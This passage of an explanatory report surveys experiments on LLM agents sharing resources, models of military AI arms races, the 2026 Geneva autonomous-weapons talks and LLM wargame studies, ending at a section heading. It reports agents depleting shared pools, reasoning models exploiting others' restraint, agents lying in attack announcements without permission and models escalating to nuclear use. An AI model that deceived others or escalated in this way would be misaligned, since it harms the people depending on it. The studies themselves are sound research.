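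GPT-4o survived every run in a group of equals in Borah's game but about half of its GovSim runs, so the high scores for groups of equals do not show that newer models have learned restraint. Borah's game gives agents less incentive to take more, because each agent also earns a quarter of whatever stays in the pool each round, while a GovSim agent earns nothing from a fish until it catches it. In Borah's game, taking another $3 from the pool brings an agent $1 but reduces its share of what remains by 75 cents, for an immediate gain of 25 cents.

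Borah took the boss and king roles from a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which powerful leaders also damaged cooperation among people. The participants played only once, however, so a human king had no later harvests to lose.

### Impatience

Borah's AI kings did stand to lose later harvests if they took too much. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each and leave $75. A king who takes $15 of this earns $20, including a share of what remains, and can repeat this each round to earn $240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 once. On average, GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what they found. Their groups earned $42, whereas groups of equals running the same model earned $1,032. Even a king who kept the whole $42 would have earned far less than one of four equals, so selfishness alone cannot explain this behaviour.

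Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used their energy reserve game to examine impatience more systematically. Each of four agents generates electricity by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night, 2.75 kWh more than its daytime surplus. Together they need 11 kWh a round from a shared reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. They cannot talk to one another and are not told that the game has 24 rounds. They are instructed to keep their own power on and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily can reduce its future capacity.

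The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and in the main experiment they varied only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least 11 kWh a round, but overdrew it when it could replace at most 10 kWh. At the lowest rate, 9.17 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

The agents could have avoided this by slightly reducing their demand, which each of them was able to do. At the lowest rate, they were short by less than 2 kWh a round, out of the 40 kWh they needed each night. Instead, they kept drawing on the reserve. More than 93 per cent of the backup electricity they then needed from the grid came in the second half of the game, so the agents that had overdrawn the reserve also faced the consequences.

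For comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do if they gave the future different weights. Users who valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before preserved the reserve, while those who valued it at 90 per cent drained it about as badly as the AI agents did. The difference compounds, so electricity 12 rounds away is worth 54 per cent of today's at the first rate but only 28 per cent at the second.

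The agents therefore behaved as if they were impatient, but the cause may have been something else. The researchers note that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. Coordination seems a serious candidate to me—

an agent that could neither talk to the others nor see what each of them had drawn had no way of knowing whether they would match its restraint.

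### Selfish instructions

Groups in GovSim can collapse even though the basic prompts encourage neither greed nor cooperation, but selfish instructions make collapse more likely. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three simulated months to settle into stable behaviour, then added a fifth whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In at least one run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

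Earlier experiments used agents that had no language and learned by trial and error. In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded each agent for the apples it gathered in a simulated orchard, where apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby. At first the agents were too unskilled to deplete the orchard, but they stripped it as they got better at gathering. They then learned to use a beam that briefly knocked rivals out of the game, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were free to pick them.

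*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups. Each model wrote a strategy once, first in words and then as code, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents with little compute. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that put the group first, and half for one that served the agent's own interest. In the shared-resource game, if all agents hold back, they take half the stock in total each round and it grows back in full. An agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much as one that holds back. If all agents harvest intensively in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

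Under these rules, the incentive to be selfish increases with the size of the group. In a group of four, a lone agent that always harvests intensively earns about 15 per cent more over the whole game than it would by holding back, and each of the others loses about 42 per cent of its harvest. In a group of 64, the same agent earns almost twice what it would by holding back, while the others lose less than 2 per cent.

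Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users with higher earnings. When the agents played in groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up with group-minded agents, and the groups scored 91 per cent on a scale from the worst possible total harvest to the best. In groups of 64, only 19 per cent of users had group-minded agents, and the score was 15 per cent. Users could cause the resource to collapse just by copying higher earners, without wanting that outcome.

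Even groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only about 50 per cent. The imitation model is simple, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that real users may stay with a familiar brand, find switching a nuisance or care about more than their own earnings.

Group size affects which explanation matters most. Four patient users of the energy reserve could have preserved it out of self-interest. In a large anonymous group, patience is not enough, because each user suffers little of the damage it causes and the others cannot single it out for punishment.

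### Discussion, punishment and laws

People who share a resource rarely rely on self-restraint alone, and researchers have given AI agents some of the other tools people use, the simplest of which is conversation. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from GovSim, overuse by the four most successful models rose by about a fifth. In most discussions, the agents had agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit. Ostrom reported that talking had a similar effect in experiments with people.

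*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) went further and let agents pass binding laws. Five agents share a lake like GovSim's, but each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left starves and drops out. After each harvest, the agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that may cap catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. Any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 games in each condition, and counted a game as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

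When the lake could easily feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent. The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks, because Rehm made six such comparisons. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time in a single comparison, and correcting for all six raises the figure to 21 per cent. When the lake could only just feed everyone, 5 per cent of groups succeeded with or without laws. When it could not feed everyone, no group succeeded without laws and one in 40 did with them.

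In this harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents. A group could survive by expelling one member in time, but the agents almost never passed the expulsion bills they wrote. Of 118 such bills whose preview named the members to be expelled, 91 would have removed two or more at once, which was more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed.

The wording of the ballot strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm took one expulsion law and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so most had not overlooked it. Anyone who lets AI agents govern a shared system would have to design what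 voters see as carefully as what the laws can do.

Savings worked about as well as expulsion, and groups lost fewer members. When Rehm gave each group a treasury of 100 units at the start, 11 of 40 groups succeeded in the harshest version, and ten of those kept all five agents. That treasury could cover a shortage of 7 units a round for the whole game, so all 40 groups could in principle have survived. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, only six groups succeeded, even though every expulsion bill became law, so the voters' reluctance was not the only obstacle.

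### Whether stronger reasoning helps

If bad arithmetic were the main cause of collapse, models that reason at length before answering should do better, but they do so only sometimes. In Rehm's harshest version, extended reasoning raised the number of successful groups from one to 11 out of 40, as the treasury did, although all 11 survived by shrinking their membership. In the energy experiment, more reasoning reduced the average shortfall in Gemini's reserve from 46 to 10 per cent of the healthy level, but brought no clear improvement for GPT or Grok.

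In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning could make cooperation worse. They used a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and let players punish one another at a cost to themselves. Borah reports that the reasoning models avoided punishing others and contributed less, which left them and their groups worse off. This is probably because the punisher bears the whole cost while the entire group benefits, so an agent that carefully calculates its own payoff will leave punishment to others. Better reasoning can help an agent recognize that a shared resource is running out, but it can also help the agent exploit others' restraint.

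### What carries over to real deployments

Most of the 2026 experiments used small, cheap models, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, because long simulations with many agents are expensive. Borah tested GPT-5 and o3, but both date from 2025. These results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Arithmetic failures are the most likely to disappear as models improve. Until then, an operator who knows the sustainable limit can put it in the prompt.

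Many of the groups also consisted of identical copies, which can cause further problems. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to pick different objects without communicating. The copies tended to choose the same object, correct themselves in the same way and match again. Yuan and colleagues then had agents work out a division of labour from their assigned roles and the scene. In GovSim, this raised the total harvest to 400 units, from 207 when the agents tried to predict one another. Real deployments would mix more models than these experiments do, but copies would still often interact because many users rely on the same few models.

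The games are much simpler than real life. GovSim agents know exactly how much fish there is and how fast it grows, whereas people in the Norwegian lobster fishery misread its decline for decades. Real stocks also grow more slowly than simulated ones, which gives an impatient user more reason to take everything now. Other differences make the real world safer. The owner of a shared server can limit each customer's requests, and a coastguard can seize a boat, while most of these simulated agents faced no outside authority.

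Small changes to a prompt can also reverse a result. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents that they were on good or bad terms with one another. Groups on good terms did clearly better in ten of 12 combinations of model and type of relationship. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral produced different results from saying nothing. In Rehm's experiment, the share of agents willing to accept their own expulsion under severe scarcity ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on a short note about self-interest or duty to the community. A developer who wants to know how agents will treat a shared resource has to test them with the prompts they will receive.

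This matters because the selfish prompts in these experiments are fairly realistic. An assistant that books tables, moves savings or buys electricity works for one user, who has little reason to tell it to leave anything for other people. Better models will not remove this incentive, so selfish instructions look more likely than poor arithmetic to cause trouble. The remedies are then the usual prices, quotas and enforcement, applied to the agents' owners as well as to the agents.

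Few of these experiments let agents fight. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players share a biosphere and can build weapons. If a player with five military units attacks one with two, each loses two, and the attacker can seize up to three units of the victim's industry. If the players use up the biosphere, they all lose. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage, so the results may not hold for agents with accurate information.

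Agents attacked more often when they could see their neighbours' resources, but they also preserved more of the biosphere and more of them survived together. Announcing attacks in advance lowered the risk of extinction without stopping the fighting, and some agents lied in these announcements without permission. The resource did better while the players fought more, as in DeepMind's orchard, so an agent that takes good care of a shared resource may still be quick to attack the others who depend on it.

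## Arms races in military AI

Governments look at what their rivals have when they set their weapons budgets each year, so the security dilemma can keep two states arming against each other for decades. AI could make each state react more strongly to the other. It could also tempt a state to field systems it has barely tested, or to attack a rival that is about to pull ahead.

### Richardson's arms spiral

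Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson developed the best-known model of an arms race. In a version with two identical states, each state's arms change every year by *k* times the rival's arms, minus its own arms, plus 1. The first term represents fear of the rival, and *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to it. The second represents the burden of upkeep and taxes, which grows with the arsenal. The 1 represents what the state would build even without a rival, out of ambition or an old grievance.

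If both states hold *x*, their arms stop changing when *kx* − *x* + 1 = 0, so they settle at *x* = 1/(1 − *k*). In the table, both states start with no arms.

| *k* | Arms after 10 years | Arms after 20 years | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | none |

The small move from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final level, from 5 to 10. At 1, each side adds one unit a year forever, and above 1 the yearly additions keep growing. Early on, it is hard to tell whether a race will settle. After ten years, a race at 0.9 has reached 6.5 and a race at 1 has reached 10.

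If the two states react with different strengths, the race still levels off as long as their values of *k* multiply to less than 1. A state that reacts weakly can therefore restrain one that reacts strongly. With values of 1.1 and 0.8, for example, the arsenals level off at 17.5 and 15.

Richardson described his equations as describing what people would do if they did not stop to think, and he thought governments could behave differently. The model closely fitted the spending of Europe's two alliances before 1914, but researchers who later tried it on other rivalries got mixed results, partly because military budgets also depend on habit and domestic politics.

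Arms races don't always end in war. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace compared 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which both sides had been arming rapidly, but only three of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted each world war once for every pair of enemies, and Paul Diehl found a much weaker link when he recounted the cases in 1983.

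### How AI could strengthen the reaction

Satellite images let a state count a rival's warships and missile silos, but they don't show whether a software update has enabled the rival's drones to coordinate their attacks. A cautious planner will guess high. If two states would each react to the other's true strength with *k* = 0.8, but each overestimates that strength by 50%, both behave as if *k* were 1.2 and their arms levels never settle. Around 1960, many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. But secrecy can also keep *k* low for a while, because states don't arm against capabilities they haven't noticed.

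Fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead could raise *k* further. A state that falls a year behind in building warships can build more the next year, but it might never catch up in AI if AI systems help to design their successors. This fear mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the race towards AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China each hurry because slowing down could give the other a decisive edge.

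The belief that a lead in AI would last can change policy before anyone knows whether the belief is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a special advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

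Arms-control treaties may do little to calm fears about rivals' military AI, because compliance is hard to verify. American and Soviet inspectors could count missile launchers, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and the same data centre can train a translation tool one week and a targeting system the next. Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model. However, inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by counting them.

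Rivals may have reason to cooperate even without much trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In this analysis, these shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

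### Trading safety for speed

In Richardson's model, states choose only how much to build, but a state in a hurry must also decide how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams, which could be companies or governments, competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

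A team can make up for a lack of skill by skimping on safety, but the larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less skimping helps. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows the probability of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
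|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill plays a greater role. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

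For example, suppose everyone knows that the leading team has a capability of 1.5 and the runner-up 1.2. At maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead, because if it took more care, the runner-up could drop its own precautions and overtake it. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If neither team knew its position, each would choose more safety, because taking less care would only slightly raise its chance of winning and could cause a disaster in a race it might have won anyway.

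Knowing more can also lower the risk. In the table's third row, where enmity is moderate, the risk is lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each team knows only its own. When capabilities are private, a weak team takes big risks in the hope that the others are weak too. If it could see that a rival was far ahead, it would not take those risks.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, openness can make a race more dangerous when it reveals who is ahead. A government could let inspectors check its safety testing without revealing that, so arms controllers could still seek some of the openness they usually want between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Their race has a single prize and a single finish, so it fits a contest for AGI better than the yearly buying of drones.

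### When a rival is about to pull ahead

An arms race can also end in preventive war, which is Fearon's leading example of a commitment problem. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 0.3.

- War now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A.
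- Next year, war would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B, so B will not accept less than 60 in any deal.
- The best deal A can expect next year is therefore 100 − 60 = 40.

A does better by attacking now. War today would leave B with only 30, and both sides would do better if B gave A 55 next year and kept 45. But B cannot credibly promise this, because in a year it will have the power to demand 60. B could still avoid the war by giving A something worth between 10 and 30 today, provided A could keep it afterwards.

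War is attractive to A in this example only because of the particular numbers. If war cost each side more than 15, A would do better to wait. A also has to be fairly sure that the shift is coming. If the balance might instead stay as it is, A could hope for a deal of up to 70 next year. Assuming it would get the best deal possible next year, A attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely.

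In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This main finding fits with how uncertain forecasts of AGI usually are, and with the fact that a war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than any prize is worth. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

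A state that already has AGI may have more reason to attack preventively than a state without it, because it knows that the technology works and that its advantage will shrink when others catch up. A state without AGI has to guess what its rival will achieve. The nearest precedent is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and although some prominent people favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, no president did.

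The danger also depends on how strongly leaders believe that AI will be powerful. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concluded from the RAND study that policy advisers face a dilemma. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may help them prepare, but it may also give them a reason to strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of attack could stabilise competition over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If any state tried to dominate the world through AI, they argue, rivals would sabotage its project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The rest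 of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen each state's own economy and armed forces.

A state loses less by carrying out sabotage than by going to war, so it could find sabotage worthwhile more often. In the example, A would gain from any sabotage that kept its chance at 0.6 and made it lose less than 10, even if it then got the worst deal it would accept. But MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act beforehand, on intelligence about a secret project, and nobody has agreed how much progress counts as a bid for dominance. The sabotaged state may also move its data centres underground and start again.

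Several strategists have looked for more stable approaches. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed MAIM and its policy implications. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. Their measures include a more resilient AI industry and better defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the example, resilience would make the shift in power smaller. If A's chance next year were 0.45 instead of 0.3, it could hope for a deal worth 55 and would have less reason to fight.

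These replies differ from MAIM partly on facts that nobody can settle yet, such as how suddenly AGI would arrive. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the uncertain period before AGI or the rapid race itself is more dangerous. Recent history suggests that the target's ability to retaliate matters. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so covert sabotage between them seems much more likely than open attack.

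### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon openly treats Chinese forces as the standard to beat. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds. Its 2026 budget request nevertheless included a separate section for autonomous systems for the first time, worth $13.4 billion. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. Congress does not have to grant these requests, and much of the money would buy airframes and engines rather than AI.

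The US military also shows signs of trading safety for speed. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Soon afterwards, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

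China's armed forces are working towards what they call "intelligentized" warfare, and in September 2025 they paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots through Beijing. Their official budget for 2026 rose by 7 per cent to about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), but China does not publish a figure for AI. In the best-known outside estimate, researchers at Georgetown University used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to put AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year, close to American spending at the time. That estimate is now too old to show which country is ahead.

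These programmes show that each country watches the other, but they don't give a value for *k*, because both countries would probably buy some of these systems anyway, to save money or because the technology had become available.

### Autonomy in the Ukraine war

The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of each side reacting to the other. Both armies rely on small drones that pilots steer by radio, and each jams the other's signals. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone over the last few hundred metres without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Both sides also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a long trailing optical fibre instead of by radio.

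In these systems a person still picks the target, but Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using an American-designed Nvidia chip. Reports conflict on how common this is. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet that any army uses fully autonomous lethal weapons, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places. Both claims are hard to check because a drone's wreckage does not usually show whether a person approved its last attack.

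The war in Ukraine is also a poor guide to peacetime, because armies at war will take only weeks to adopt anything that works, and each side can see the results on the battlefield.

### Chips and critical minerals

Rivals can also slow each other down by withholding the hardware AI needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In October 2022, the United States banned sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, partly to hold back Chinese military AI. It has since tightened the rules several times, but in late 2025 it loosened them to allow sales of one powerful Nvidia chip.

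China controls materials further up the supply chain. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in drone motors and missile fins. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into radar. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and two other minerals to the United States. It announced much wider controls on rare earths in October 2025, and President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce that suspended the newest measures.

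The quarrel followed Richardson's model, with each step provoking another, but it stopped when both sides saw how much they stood to lose. This kind of dependence can restrain states, but it also gives each a reason to build its own mines and factories. Once it has them, a cut-off would hurt less and the restraint would weaken.

Taiwan is the most dangerous issue in the US-China rivalry. China claims the island, and some analysts fear that export controls on chips could give Beijing less to lose from a war that stopped TSMC's production. Others think TSMC's factories protect Taiwan, because Chinese industry needs them too. Competition over minerals or fish alone is unlikely to start a war, because finding another source usually costs less than fighting.

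### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Many researchers think "arms race" misdescribes competition over AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon. It is a general-purpose technology, useful in hospitals and offices as well as armies, and companies do most of the development. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes five separate races, only one of them for military power. A country could lead in one and trail in another. Jackson argues for making resilience and risk management central parts of a competitive strategy.

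Critics argue that speed matters less than governments suppose. Jeffrey Ding, who studies the rise and fall of great powers, argues that countries gained more from spreading earlier general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first. If he is right, a rival's lead of a few months in the best model would be no reason to panic. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race can help to create one. In Richardson's terms, people who believe they are in a race will react more strongly to their rivals (a higher *k*).

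Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race because spending on it was too small, at around 1 per cent of American defence spending. He still feared that rivals would cut corners on testing. The 2027 defence budget request weakens his argument about spending, although even $54 billion is less than 4 per cent of the total of about $1.5 trillion. "Arms race" now seems a fair term for drones and the software that guides them. It fits AI as a whole poorly, because one country's better medical software does not harm another country.

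### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

In Richardson's model, two states can stop a spiral if both agree to react less. The main attempt to agree on limits for autonomous weapons is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After more than a decade of talks, its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. On 21 November, they agreed to keep working for two more years.

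Most governments had wanted more. In October, 163 states had voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China was one of nine states that abstained. At the conference, around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block the rest.

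*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a working paper that sets out the United States' reasons for opposing a ban. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding document. It argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that governments can agree nonbinding rules sooner and update them more easily as technology changes, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and said that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

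Russia agreed that existing law is enough. In an October interview with Interfax, *Олег Постников*, the foreign ministry official Oleg Postnikov said that states should first settle basic terms, including what "artificial intelligence" means. He added that the countries calling for an immediate ban mostly have no serious programmes. That is partly true, and it also suggests a simpler motive for opposing a ban, since states that already have such weapons, or expect to have them soon, would give up the most.

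Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

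The opponents weakened the text by getting key phrases replaced or removed. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty, at about two in the morning on the last night, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* also quotes the conference's president as saying that some delegations, which he did not name, objected to "negotiate".

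Under the final text, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention or remain a set of guidelines. The work will end three years sooner than the United States had proposed, but any member can still block a binding result.

Even a strong protocol might not slow an arms race much. The convention exists to limit suffering, so its rules would govern how armies use autonomous weapons, but probably not how many they own. A ban on weapons that target people would still leave states free to compete in autonomous aircraft, submarines and missile defences. A protocol could still slow the race somewhat if it helped states trust each other to keep a person in control, and that trust gave them less reason to rush their own systems into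 service.

Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, for example through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments did something similar in 1997 with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Most countries gave up their mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they thought they might need mines against Russia, which had never given up its own.

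## What language models choose in simulated crises

The Geneva talks concern weapons that select their own targets, not software that advises a government on whether to use force. Armed forces are already exploring such software. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five LLMs as planners in a simulated conflict. If a model tends to recommend force, it could push a crisis towards war even when people make every decision.

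Researchers look for such tendencies with wargames, in which players take the roles of governments or commanders and choose moves in an invented crisis. Models almost never use a nuclear weapon in some of these tests and use one almost every time in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers built the test.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional nations, some content with the world order and some hoping to change it. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model then described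 the consequences.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in some form, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. The simulated nations also tended to arm against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so it cannot show whether they would have escalated less.

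*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts, who worked in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. On the first move, each team advised the president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team had to respond to China's reaction. Across the two moves, there were 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. In the main comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games by writing out the discussions of imaginary six-person teams.

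GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but the study's results were more mixed. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. On the second move, there was no clear pattern.

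The number of actions on which a model matches the experts is a poor guide to its safety, because it gives firing on a ship the same weight as increasing arms production. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, yet it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically.

The simulated teams were also poor stand-ins for people. Their members hardly disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Some briefings also listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Listing them made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last.

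*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a third study from 2024, in which Shrivastava and colleagues let models answer in their own words. Rewording a prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have this problem.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

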